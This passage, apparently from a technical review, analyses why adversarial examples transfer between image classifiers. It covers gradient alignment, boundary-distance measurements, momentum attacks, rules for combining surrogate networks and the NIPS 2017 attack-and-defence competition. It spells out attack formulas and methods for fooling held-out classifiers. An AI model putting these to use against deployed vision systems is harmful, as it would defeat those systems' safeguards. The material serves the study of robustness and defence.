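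Applying the same method to the actual cosines for each held-out network gives about 0.02 for GoogLeNet, 0.04 for VGG-16, and 0.04 to 0.05 for each of the ResNets. The ensemble's targeted success rates followed the same order, lowest on GoogLeNet and highest on the ResNets. Five networks are too few to establish a rule, and the paper gave the cosines to only two decimal places. The three ResNets also share a design, which could raise both their cosines and their success rates. Still, one would expect this pattern if the ensemble attack works by amplifying a weak common signal.

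### Shared mistakes and one-sided transfer

Agreement on wrong labels, for images built on VGG-16, follows a similar order:

| Pair of networks | Average gradient cosine | Same wrong label, when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two ResNets | 0.03–0.04 | 29–40% |
| VGG-16 and a ResNet | 0.02 | 18–23% |
| VGG-16 and GoogLeNet | 0.02 | 17% |
| GoogLeNet and a ResNet | 0.01 | 13–20% |

The agreement does not depend on the 100-step optimiser. One-step attacks on VGG-16 produced agreement rates of 13% to 35% for steps along the raw gradient and 13% to 43% for steps along its sign. The networks therefore seem to share some neighbouring regions, as the three ResNets did on the anemone fish maps. This agreement is stronger evidence of alignment than the errors alone, because two networks that are merely fragile would not be expected to give the same wrong label out of 999.

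The result is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on images with random noise but did not report how often the networks agreed on the wrong label for those images. If the networks agreed just as often there, their agreement would reflect how networks in general respond to degraded photographs and would have little to do with VGG-16's gradient.

Untargeted transfer between individual pairs of models follows the cosines poorly. GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 have a cosine of 0.01 in either direction, but images built on ResNet-152 left GoogLeNet with an accuracy of 11%, while images built on GoogLeNet left ResNet-152 with 39%.

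In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019), Adam, Smirnov and colleagues attributed this kind of asymmetry in pairs of models with the same architecture to differences in the lengths of the models' gradients. In the formula for the rise in loss, the same step at the same angle raises the loss more for a network with a longer gradient. GoogLeNet's high error rate under random noise would fit this explanation, but the 2016 paper contains no gradient lengths to test it.

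Adam and colleagues nonetheless considered the angle fundamental. They trained pairs of models together and reported that a simple change to training reduced transfer between them. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found an even closer link in a narrower setting. It compared versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, protected by different arrangements of autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct their input. The gradient cosine was "an almost perfect predictor" of transfer between those versions. The versions were similar, so differences in sensitivity may have mattered less than they do between GoogLeNet and a ResNet.

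### Small perturbations and the hole in VGG-16's region

The networks' decision boundaries do not coincide exactly. If they did, the smallest perturbation that fooled one network would also fool the others, but at an RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6, Liu and colleagues' images seldom fooled any network but the surrogate. The correct label stayed among the other networks' five most probable labels for at least 98% of the images.

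Even these small perturbations caused more errors in other networks than random noise did, so the networks share a weakness at small distances too, though a slight one. Averaged over all pairs, the other networks misclassified about 8% of the images. Random noise with an RMSD of 4.9, three to four times as large, caused errors on fewer than 2% on average.

In the anemone fish map, VGG-16's central patch has a small hole where the network gives a wrong label. None of the other four patches has one, so an image inside the hole fools only VGG-16. Liu and colleagues proposed that such holes may partly explain why adversarial examples with small distortion exist but seldom transfer.

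The hole cannot be the whole reason, because small perturbations built on the other four networks also failed to transfer, although those networks had no holes in this plane. The calculation with cosines offers a simpler account that applies to all five networks and requires no holes. If a perturbation built on VGG-16 with an RMSD of 1.5 had a cosine of 0.02 with ResNet-152's gradient, it would move the image only 0.03 in that direction, far less than the 0.43 needed for the tiger shark. Under this account, small perturbations fail to transfer because the other networks' boundaries lie farther out, as the MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

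How well the boundaries appear to align therefore depends on the scale of the map. Boundaries that nearly touch on a map tens of pixel values wide can still be several pixel values apart, which is more than enough to stop a small perturbation from transferring.

### Repeated crossings along one line

Liu and colleagues found a more complicated boundary when they moved another photograph along VGG-16's gradient and recorded whether ResNet-152 classified it correctly at each distance. As the distance grew, ResNet-152's label soon became wrong, then correct, then wrong, then correct again, and finally stayed wrong. They counted four intervals of distortion that mislead the network, but their text describes only three.

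On such a line, there is no single distance to the boundary, because a perturbation that works at one size can fail at a larger size and work again at a still larger one. The researchers therefore checked distances in increments of 0.1 to find the smallest step along VGG-16's gradient that would fool both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. They did not use a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible distances, because it assumes that the label changes only once.

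For all 100 images, a step with an RMSD below 81 fooled both networks. But 81 is nearly a third of the full range of pixel values, and random noise less than half as strong caused errors on 33% to 64% of images, depending on the network, which makes the success rate less impressive. The variation in distance is more informative. A step of 23.7 fooled ResNet-152 on 80% of images, but the most resistant image needed more than three times that. A single image can therefore mislead readers about how closely two boundaries align.

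### What a flat slice can reveal

Slices show distances accurately, unlike many other pictures of high-dimensional data. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with projections, which flatten the whole space onto a plane and so distort distances and can place different inputs on the same spot. Where two outlines nearly touch on the anemone fish map, the boundaries are close at that point. The map therefore shows that, for at least one photograph, five networks' boundaries run close together in some plane, and that a direction computed from one network can lead out of the correct region on four others.

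The map gives less support for alignment in other directions. Its vertical axis adds little evidence because it is a random direction. Networks with similar resistance to noise will tend to have boundaries at similar distances along a random direction, even if they share no particular weakness. Agreement along the horizontal axis is more informative, but that axis follows only VGG-16's gradient. Images built on GoogLeNet transferred less well to the ResNets than those built on VGG-16, so a map based on GoogLeNet's gradient might have shown larger gaps between the boundaries.

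Paiton and colleagues used ResNets and 100 images from CIFAR-10. For each image, they looked for the shortest perturbation that reached the boundary, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. For an ordinarily trained network, people could hardly see even the fiftieth perturbation. A network thus has dozens of perpendicular directions that lead to a nearby boundary, and the gradient is only one of them. This makes the perpendicular gradients even less puzzling, since two networks could have entirely different steepest directions and still share many of the others. The experiment did not test whether they do, because it measured each network's boundary separately.

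The same study found that boundaries curve more within the space of these adversarial directions than within random ones. The anemone fish plane combines one adversarial direction with one random direction, so the boundaries may look smoother there than they would in a plane of two adversarial directions.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argued that whether an adversarial example transfers between two models depends solely on their decision boundaries. This is true almost by definition, since an image fools both networks exactly when it lies outside both correct regions. Alignment explains transfer only if it holds for many images and could have failed to hold. The paper also warned that the choice of test images can greatly change the measured transfer rate between the same two models. A map of one photograph is the extreme case of this problem, because it relies on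 a single image.

Testing whether decision boundaries generally align requires measuring the distance between them for many images and in several kinds of directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues made the first such measurements five months later, in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017).

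## 2017: measuring the distance between decision boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between decision boundaries instead of comparing their outlines by eye. They moved each input along a straight line, recorded how far it moved before each model changed its label, and compared the distances. They could then average the results over a whole test set.

They worked on two small tasks, MNIST and DREBIN. DREBIN is a collection of Android apps that a classifier must sort into malicious and harmless, and they reduced it to 1,000 yes-or-no features per app. For each task they trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and a fully connected network, which has no convolutional layers. An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes.

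### Two distances along a line

Each line starts at an input x and runs towards some other point x′. Its direction is the unit vector

d = (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The minimum distance for a model f is the smallest step along the line that changes its label:

MinDist(f, x) = min { ε > 0 : f(x + εd) ≠ f(x) }

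The inter-boundary distance is the gap between two models' minimum distances along the same line:

InterDist(f₁, f₂, x) = | MinDist(f₁, x) − MinDist(f₂, x) |

Suppose the surrogate changes its label after 1.6 units and the target model after 2.0. The gap is 0.4, and the attacker has to go 0.4 past the surrogate's boundary to fool the target. If the distances are swapped, the gap is still 0.4, but the attacker needs no extra distance.

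Tramèr and colleagues chose x′ in three ways:

- **Legitimate direction:** x′ is the nearest test input that belongs to a different class.
- **Adversarial direction:** x′ is an adversarial example built on the first model.
- **Random direction:** x′ is a random point of the input space to which the first model gives a different label than it gives x.

They searched each line in steps of 0.05. MNIST images have 784 pixels, scaled here from 0 to 1, so a distance of 1 corresponds to an RMSD of about 9 on a 0-to-255 scale. For DREBIN, they allowed fractional feature values during the search, which made the measurements finer but meant that most points on those lines don't describe any possible app.

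### Gaps smaller than the distance to the boundary

Boundaries were closest to the input in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to either. In a typical case, logistic regression on MNIST, the boundary was about 4 units away in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from it. The pattern was the same on DREBIN and when distance was measured as the sum of absolute changes.

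In the legitimate direction, two accurate models can fairly easily have a gap smaller than the minimum distance, because both must change their label somewhere between an image of a 3 and the nearest image of a 7. If each boundary fell at an independent random point on that line, the average distance to a boundary would be half the line's length and the average gap a third of it, so the gap would be two thirds of the distance. The measured ratio for logistic regression was below one quarter, so the boundaries are closer together than accuracy alone requires. However, any two models that put their boundaries about halfway between classes would give a similar result.

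The adversarial direction is a better test because the second model need not change its label there. It also produced the exception, since the gaps were much larger when the direction came from the SVM. Tramèr and colleagues thought the likely reason was that their SVM consisted of separate classifiers, each trained to tell one digit from all the rest, which changes the optimisation problem an attacker must solve. They had also used a different attack on the SVM than on the other two models. The exception may therefore reflect the direction more than the location of the SVM's boundary.

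### Adversarial training and a sum of averages

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. In earlier experiments, networks trained this way still misclassified adversarial images generated using other models. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the training left the decision boundary roughly where it was and only made the gradients less useful to an attacker trying to find it, an effect known as gradient masking.

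To check whether adversarial training moves the decision boundary far enough to stop transfer, they took directions from an ordinary MNIST network and measured the gap between its boundary and that of a second network, trained first without and then with adversarial training. In the adversarial direction, the average distance to the first network's boundary was 1.64, and adversarial training increased the average gap between the boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63. The sum of 1.64 and 0.63 is 2.27, well within the perturbation budget of 5, so they concluded that the boundary had moved too little.

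Because 2.27 is a sum of averages, some images may need more than the budget of 5 units. For example, the average would also be 2.27 if 90% of images needed a distance of 1.5 and the other 10% needed 9.2. Distances are never negative, so at most 2.27/5, or 45%, of the images can need more than 5 units. The second network's label therefore changes within the budget for at least 55% of images, which is a much weaker result than the comparison of 2.27 with 5 suggests.

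Because the definition uses an absolute value, a gap of 0.63 counts the same whether the adversarially trained network's boundary lies beyond the first network's or in front of it. So the average distance to the adversarially trained network's boundary could be anywhere from 1.01 to 2.27.

Later measurements show that adversarial training can move boundaries a long way. On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation that fooled each network. Perturbations of length 2 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 2% and an adversarially trained network's to 69%. At length 4, both were below 1%, so a budget of 5 is large enough to hide the difference. Each network was tested with perturbations found from its own boundary, so these figures do not measure transfer directly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) did measure it, and reported that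 attacks transferred less between two networks trained on strong iterated attacks than between two ordinary ones, and less still when the trained networks were larger. The claim that adversarial training hardly moves the boundary therefore holds for the networks and large budget of the original experiment, but not in general.

### Counting perpendicular directions

Two models' decision boundaries may be close together along one adversarial direction but differ in all the others. Tramèr and colleagues therefore counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a surrogate model, and how many of those also fool a target model.

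They treated the loss as linear around the image. If it must rise by γ before the label changes, and the perturbation may have a length of at most ε, the perturbation's cosine with the gradient g must be at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

The paper swaps the numerator and denominator of this ratio, but the lemma that uses it is correct: in d dimensions, the maximum number of mutually perpendicular directions whose cosine with the gradient is at least α is the smaller of d and 1/α², rounded down.

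The upper limit on k follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared cosines between a vector and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so if k of them are each at least α², then kα² ≤ 1. Rotating k perpendicular axes until their average points along the gradient reaches this limit, because each axis then has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient.

The number of directions grows with the square of the budget. A budget of twice the distance to the boundary along the gradient gives 4 directions, and a budget of ten times that distance gives 100. The researchers did not know γ, so they tried several values for each image and kept the one that gave the most misclassified perturbations.

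With a budget of 5 on MNIST, they obtained these averages:

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | Random mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The last two columns refer to full-length perturbations drawn at random from the space the directions span. The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the fully connected pair, for which 56% of the directions transferred. Only 15% of the directions transferred for the convolutional pair, which is closer to the image classifiers that Liu and colleagues attacked.

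The mixtures transferred more often than the separate directions did, which positive weights would explain. An equal mixture of all the directions is the gradient, so most mixtures with positive weights follow the gradient more closely than any single direction does.

For DREBIN, the researchers ranked the features by their influence on the output and split the most influential into separate groups of at most ten. Because the groups share no features, changing one group at a time gives perpendicular perturbations. On average, 42 of these fooled the surrogate and 22 also fooled the target. Changing ten random features caused no more errors than leaving the app unchanged, so the errors depended on which features were changed.

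An alternative search method on MNIST looked for perturbations only within the region around each image where the surrogate is exactly linear. It found an average of 2.58 perpendicular directions per image, of which an average of 0.45 transferred, and none transferred for 70% of the images.

### How far to trust the counts

"Subspace" is too strong a word for these sets of directions, though Tramèr and colleagues used it. A subspace contains the zero perturbation, which fools no model, and the reverse of every direction, which in the linear approximation lowers the loss. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a follow-up with the same first author, mainly about defending against transfer attacks, instead described a cone whose dimension changes with the perturbation budget.

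A more damaging objection came from Paiton and colleagues, who pointed out that the MNIST directions were no longer perpendicular when they reached the networks. The 2017 procedure clipped every pixel to the valid range after adding the perturbation. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, so they can change in only one direction, and clipping removes roughly half of the changes and leaves the rest overlapping. On an image containing only such pixels, clipping two unrelated random perturbations reduces the angle between them from 90 degrees to about 71. Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images and found no pair of directions that was still exactly perpendicular. They concluded that the claims about dimension rest on "ill-defined subspaces".

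Their own search kept every perturbation perpendicular to the others and within the legal range. For more than 95% of MNIST images, it found fewer than 30 directions, compared with an average of 44 in 2017. The two counts are not directly comparable, because this search always starts with the shortest perturbation. On a linear model, the first direction would be the gradient, and no perpendicular direction would raise the loss. The 2017 method divides the gradient among as many directions as possible, so it would give a higher count even without clipping.

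The objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact numbers than on the finding that several distinct perturbations can transfer. It is weaker for DREBIN, where the perturbations changed separate groups of features and about half of the perturbations still transferred.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* extended the count to ImageNet and to budgets that limit the change to each pixel value. The construction is simplest for four directions. Each perturbation follows the sign of the gradient in three of four equal, randomly chosen groups of pixel values and opposes it in the fourth, which is different for each perturbation. Any two perturbations have the same sign on half of the pixel values and opposite signs on the other half, so they are perpendicular. Each has a cosine of 0.5 with the sign of the gradient, which is again 1/√k, the best possible value.

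*Ensemble Adversarial Training* used versions of this construction to look for up to 100 adversarial directions per image. On an ordinary Inception v3, 30% of 500 images had more than 50. On a version with adversarial training, about 80% of the images had none at budgets of 10 or more, while most of the others had at least 90. Gradient masking probably explains the zeros, since a method that builds every direction from the gradient finds nothing when the gradient is misleading, even if a boundary is close. The counts are for each network separately, so they do not show how many directions two ImageNet networks share.

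### Perturbations computed from class averages

The measurements left open why separately trained models should share directions at all. For tasks with two classes, Tramèr and colleagues proved that the data alone can sometimes force them to. Their perturbation requires no model. It moves each input from the average of its own class towards the average of the other:

r = −ε · y · δ / ‖δ‖, with δ = ½ (mean of class +1 − mean of class −1)

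where y is the input's class, +1 or −1.

The idea builds on *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), which proved that if the averages of two classes are close together, small perturbations can fool every linear classifier with a low error rate. The 2017 theorem extends this to classifiers of the form

f(x) = w·φ(x) + b

where φ turns the input into features and the sign of f gives the class. In a neural network, φ is every layer except the last. The theorem has two conditions:

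1. The weights w must point broadly from one class average to the other in the space of features. If δ_φ is half the difference between those averages, the cosine Δ between w and δ_φ must be much larger than the model's error rate.
2. The features must roughly preserve the direction of the perturbation. The change φ(x + r) − φ(x) has a part along δ_φ, of size a, and a sideways part of size c, both in units of the length of δ_φ. The average of −y·a must be at least 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × the average of |c|.

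The 1 in the second condition stands for half the distance between the class averages, which is about how far an average input must move to reach the boundary. The other term allows for sideways movement that might push the input back. If both conditions hold, the only guarantee is that the perturbation fools the model with a probability above zero.

The allowance in the proof is wrong because it assumes that the cosine between w and the sideways direction is at most 1 − Δ, when the correct limit is √(1 − Δ²). Correcting this raises the factor in front of the average of |c| from 0.96 to 1.69 when Δ is 0.51, so the corrected condition is harder to meet than the published one.

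The researchers tested four models on telling 3s from 7s, with a perturbation of length 4:

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images | Δ | Met the published second condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The error does not affect the linear model, because its features are the pixels themselves and the perturbation causes no sideways movement. The quadratic and fully connected models would need rechecking. The drops in accuracy do not depend on the proof, and they are large for a perturbation that uses no gradient, although some of the shifted images contain a faint trace of the other digit.

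The convolutional network had the highest Δ of the four and failed only the second condition, because its layers did not preserve the direction of the shift well enough. It still misclassified 24% of the shifted images. The theorem therefore does not explain transfer between networks like those in the 2016 study, even on a task this simple. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) later derived limits on robustness that cover classifiers of every kind, under the assumption that a smooth function of many random numbers generates the data.

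### Two accurate models that share no adversarial examples

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which two accurate models are each easy to fool but do not share adversarial examples, so the class-mean argument does not apply everywhere.

The researchers started with a linear and a quadratic model for telling 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial perturbations of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two pixels at the centre of every image, allowing negative values. The two pixels had opposite signs in images of 3s and the same sign in images of 7s. This is the pattern of the logical operation XOR, which depends on whether two inputs differ.

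No weighted sum of these two pixels separates matching signs from opposite ones, so the linear model still uses the shape of the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels. The product is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7, so its sign predicts the label perfectly.

After retraining, both models were still easy to fool, but in different ways. A standard gradient perturbation of the digit's shape fooled only the linear model, and reversing the sign of the product fooled only the quadratic one. (The paper describes the sign reversal as flipping the sign of the two centre pixels, but flipping both would leave the product unchanged, so the attacker must flip only one.) To fool both models, the attacker had to combine the two perturbations. An attacker using an ensemble with one surrogate of each kind would search for such a combination, while an attacker using either surrogate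 alone would have no reason to include the other perturbation.

The example also shows a weakness in using the legitimate direction to measure alignment. On a line from a 3 to a 7, both models have to change their label, and both may do so near the middle. So their boundaries can be close together between real images even if they are far apart in the directions an attacker would use.

One artificial dataset can refute a universal claim, but it does not show how often real models differ in this way. Some evidence suggests that similar networks rarely do. *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) trained pairs of convolutional networks with the same architecture on MNIST and found a strong linear relationship between their late features, even when their weights were far apart.

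Models with very different features can share weaknesses too. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples on VGG-16 and tested them on classifiers whose only input was hand-designed counts of edge directions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by between 17% and 59% of its original value. But the study's four conventional classifiers had reached only 23% to 41% validation accuracy on unaltered images, so they are a poor test of a claim about accurate models.

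Accurate networks with little attack transfer also occur in another artificial setting. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks that had to represent more features than they had dimensions, so the features' directions overlapped. The networks were more than 95% accurate, and transfer between them rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of overlapping features became more alike. As in the XOR example, the networks had access to the same inputs, and their accuracy and fragility did not determine whether attacks would transfer.

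### First crossings and whole surfaces

The inter-boundary distance compares only the points where a chosen line first crosses each boundary, whereas a distance between the whole surfaces would take into account every point on one boundary and the nearest point on the other. Two boundaries that cross the line far apart may be close together just beside it. The first crossing also does not account for any later return to the correct label, like those of ResNet-152 in 2016, so a model whose boundary is crossed within the budget may still classify the image correctly at the full budget.

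The choice of direction can matter as much as the choice of models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured how far ImageNet images had to move along directions computed on Inception v3 before other networks changed their labels. They defined distance as the largest change to any pixel value. Along the sign of the ordinary gradient, the average distance was 39.6 for Inception v4 and 35.7 for ResNet-152. When they instead used the sign of the average gradient at 20 points near Inception v3's boundary, the distances fell to 21.2 and 21.8. The networks were the same in both measurements, so the distance depends partly on how the attack chooses its direction.

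These figures also suggest that a straight line from the image reaches another network's boundary less easily on ImageNet's larger images than on MNIST. The MNIST budget of 5 was about twice the average distance of 2.27, but the common ImageNet cap of 16 is less than half of the average distance to Inception v4's boundary along the ordinary gradient. Attacks with many steps can do better than a straight line.

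Other measures cover more of the input space. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) compared classifiers from different stages of training on 500 planes, each passing through three randomly chosen training images. For each plane, it recorded the share of points that two classifiers labeled the same. This measures agreement across whole regions instead of at single crossings, but planes through real images are unlikely to contain the directions an attacker would choose. In the XOR example, such planes, like the legitimate direction, could show close agreement between the two models.

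## 2017 and 2018: ways of combining models, and a defence against transfer

While Tramèr and colleagues measured the gaps between decision boundaries, Dong and colleagues assumed those boundaries were similar and worked on the attack. They addressed a weakness of the iterated fast gradient sign method, which fooled the surrogate more often as it took more steps but fooled other networks less often. When each pixel value could change by at most 16, one large step computed on Inception v3 fooled that network on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. Ten small steps fooled Inception v3 every time, but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time.

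### Momentum

Their remedy was to follow a running total of gradients instead of the latest one:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Gradients vary greatly in size from step to step, so dividing by this sum keeps any single step from dominating. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. With μ = 0 the method is the ordinary iterated attack, and with μ = 1 the total counts every earlier gradient equally. Transfer peaked near μ = 1, the value Dong and colleagues used. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, here 16/10 = 1.6, so the change to the image can never exceed the budget.

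With momentum, the ten-step attack still fooled Inception v3 every time, and its success on Inception v4 rose to 48.8%.

Dong and colleagues explained the gain from momentum by referring to the hole that Liu and colleagues had found in VGG-16's decision region. They proposed that an ordinary iterated attack may settle in a hole where only the surrogate is wrong, while accumulated gradients carry the image past it. They showed that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with momentum, but they did not look for the holes.

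They also mentioned a simpler possibility, that steadier directions produce a larger total change. Each pixel value moves by 1.6 at every step. Over ten steps, it would typically end about 5 from where it began if its direction were random each time (1.6 × √10), and 16 away if the direction never changed. The size of the change cannot be the whole explanation, because the single large step also moves every value by 16 and transferred much less often.

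New attacks still often build on momentum. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) added its technique to eight momentum attacks, including later variants that reduce gradient variance or search for flat optima.

### Three ways to combine surrogates

An attacker with several surrogates has to merge their outputs into one loss. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of doing so, with weights wₖ that add up to 1:

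- Average the probabilities, p = Σ wₖpₖ, then take the cross-entropy. This is the objective that Liu and colleagues had stated in 2016.
- Average the logits, l = Σ wₖlₖ, then apply the softmax and take the cross-entropy.
- Compute each network's cross-entropy separately and average the losses, J = Σ wₖJₖ.

They used four networks, held out each in turn and built untargeted examples on the other three, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16. With momentum, the held-out network misclassified these shares of the images:

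| Held-out network | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities | Averaged losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Averaged logits also did best on every held-out network with one-step attacks and with iterated attacks without momentum. Some of the gaps are small for a test on 1,000 images, but chance is unlikely to explain twelve wins out of twelve. Momentum mattered more than the choice of rule, adding between 16 and 26 percentage points to the success rate of the plain iterated attack with averaged logits.

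The explanation offered for the ranking, that logits preserve the fine detail of each network's output, is rather vague. A calculation that is not in the paper suggests a more specific one. It involves a targeted attack on four equally weighted two-class networks. Three already give the target label a probability of 0.9, and the fourth gives it 0.01.

The average probability is 0.6775, and its negative logarithm is 0.39. The second rule depends only on the difference between each network's two logits. That difference is log(p/(1 − p)), or 2.20 for the first three networks and −4.60 for the fourth. These differences average 0.50, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. For the third rule, the separate losses are 0.105 for each of the first three networks and 4.61 for the fourth, and they average 1.23.

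What steers the attack is the rate at which each loss falls as one network's target logit rises, called the pull here:

| Rule | Loss | Formula for the pull | Pull on each fooled network | Pull on the unfooled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 0.39 | wₖpₖ(1 − pₖ)/p | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| Averaged logits | 0.47 | wₖ(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Averaged losses | 1.23 | wₖ(1 − pₖ) | 0.025 | 0.25 |

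When an attack has fooled three of four networks, averaging their probabilities gives almost no weight to the fourth, which is the known weakness of the 2016 objective. Averaging their logits weights all four equally, and averaging their losses puts most of the weight on the fourth.

This seems to favour averaged losses, but they came last in the experiment, which was untargeted. In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the cross-entropy of the correct label. Suppose three networks give the correct label a probability of 0.1 and the fourth still gives it 0.99. The gradient with respect to the fourth network's logit for the correct label then has a size of about 0.16 with averaged logits, 0.008 with averaged probabilities and 0.0025 with averaged losses, which is the same ranking as in the experiment. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attack can keep raising the average loss by making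 the three wrong networks more wrong. The untargeted loss that Liu and colleagues had used on single surrogates, −log(1 − p), would avoid this, because its derivative is largest for a network that is still right.

The matching order doesn't prove that this mechanism produced the ranking, because real networks have many classes and gradients of different lengths, and the study didn't measure the pulls. But the calculation does give a reason to expect that the best rule may differ between untargeted and targeted attacks.

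### The NIPS 2017 competition

Dong and colleagues entered their attack in a contest that Google Brain, a research group at Google, organised for NIPS, a machine learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, set out the rules and results. The contest had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and attackers could not query the defences. The final round worked as follows:

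1. The organisers collected 5,000 new photographs that fitted ImageNet's classes, and kept them secret.
2. They divided the photographs into batches of 100 and drew a budget for each batch at random: 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 per pixel value.
3. Each attack had 500 seconds per batch. The organisers cut back any change that exceeded the budget.
4. Every defence labelled the images from every attack.

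An attack scored a point each time it fooled one defence on one image. In the targeted track, this meant making the defence output the target label. A defence scored a point for each correct label. The organisers then converted the points to a scale from 0 to 1.

The final round included 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. TsAIL, the team of Dong and colleagues, won all three tracks. Their untargeted attack succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the runner-up and 34.6% for a one-step baseline. Their targeted attack scored 40.2%, compared with 20.0% for an iterated baseline. Their defence, a network trained to remove adversarial noise before classification, labelled 95.3% of images correctly.

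The contest's winning untargeted attack succeeded 78% of the time, and the winning defence was right 95% of the time. Both figures can be high because they are averages over all opponents, including weak ones. Against its hardest opponent, the winning attack fooled only 13.6% of images. The winning defence fell to 11.8% accuracy against one attack. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th.

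The targeted score is a poor guide to transfer. The winners wrote that targeted examples had not transferred in their own tests, so they attacked several widely used public networks. This could work because many defences contained those networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that a majority of the final defences built on a single public network, which the paper's own team had released. Every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence.

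### What entrants learned about ensembles

The winning untargeted attack averaged the logits of eight networks, four with ordinary training and four with some form of adversarial training, and took ten steps with momentum.

Sangxia Huang, who placed second in both attack tracks, averaged the losses of seven networks and applied random geometric distortions to the image before computing gradients. Huang noticed that ordinary networks added little once they were fooled, so he used a different set of surrogates for each step. With a perturbation budget of 16, the untargeted examples fooled a held-out Inception v4 on 91.7% of images. The distortions made targeted attacks much less successful, even on the surrogates.

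The team FatFingers, which placed third in that track, ran the most direct test of a combination rule for targeted attacks. They found that averaged losses beat averaged probabilities at any given number of steps, as the two-class example would predict. They argued that averaging inside the logarithm couples the networks and makes the loss hard to optimise. The average of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the averaged probabilities (1.23 against 0.39 in the example), so reducing the first also limits the second. They also dropped a surrogate from a step when its loss was already small. They did not report a comparison with averaged logits.

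Team iwiwi took fourth place in the untargeted track with a convolutional network that produced the perturbation in one pass. They trained it against eight classifiers at once. The network needed about 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for the winner. The perturbations looked like jigsaw pieces and pushed classifiers towards the label "jigsaw puzzle", which had also been a common mistake in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

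Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who placed fourth in the defence track, ran a small test of how the choice of surrogates affects transfer. Examples built on Inception v3 alone fooled a held-out Inception v4 42.5% of the time, and examples built on seven ordinary networks fooled it 80.6% of the time. The rate was only 21.9% for examples built on four adversarially trained networks, and 62.5% for examples built on nine networks, four of them adversarially trained. Using more surrogates therefore did not always increase transfer, and the kind of training mattered a great deal. These results are in some tension with the 2025 advice to mix ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, although the adversarial training available in 2017 was weaker.

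### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* used several models for defence. Ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet used one-step examples built from the network's own gradients. An Inception v3 trained this way misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples built on itself but 35.6% of those built on an undefended Inception v3, so an attacker who knew its parameters surprisingly did worse than one who didn't.

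The cause was gradient masking. The network's weights determine both the adversarial examples and the network's response to them, so training can reduce the loss by making the examples weaker. Training had made the loss curve sharply around each image, so the gradient there no longer showed which way the loss rose over longer distances. When the attack took a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

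The remedy was to build some of the examples on fixed networks, because training cannot weaken those examples. For each batch, the method picks at random either the network in training or one of two or three already trained networks, builds one-step examples on it, and replaces half of the batch with them.

The team tested the results with 20 transferred attacks: five methods, each applied to three held-out networks and to an ensemble of all three. These are the error rates at a budget of 16:

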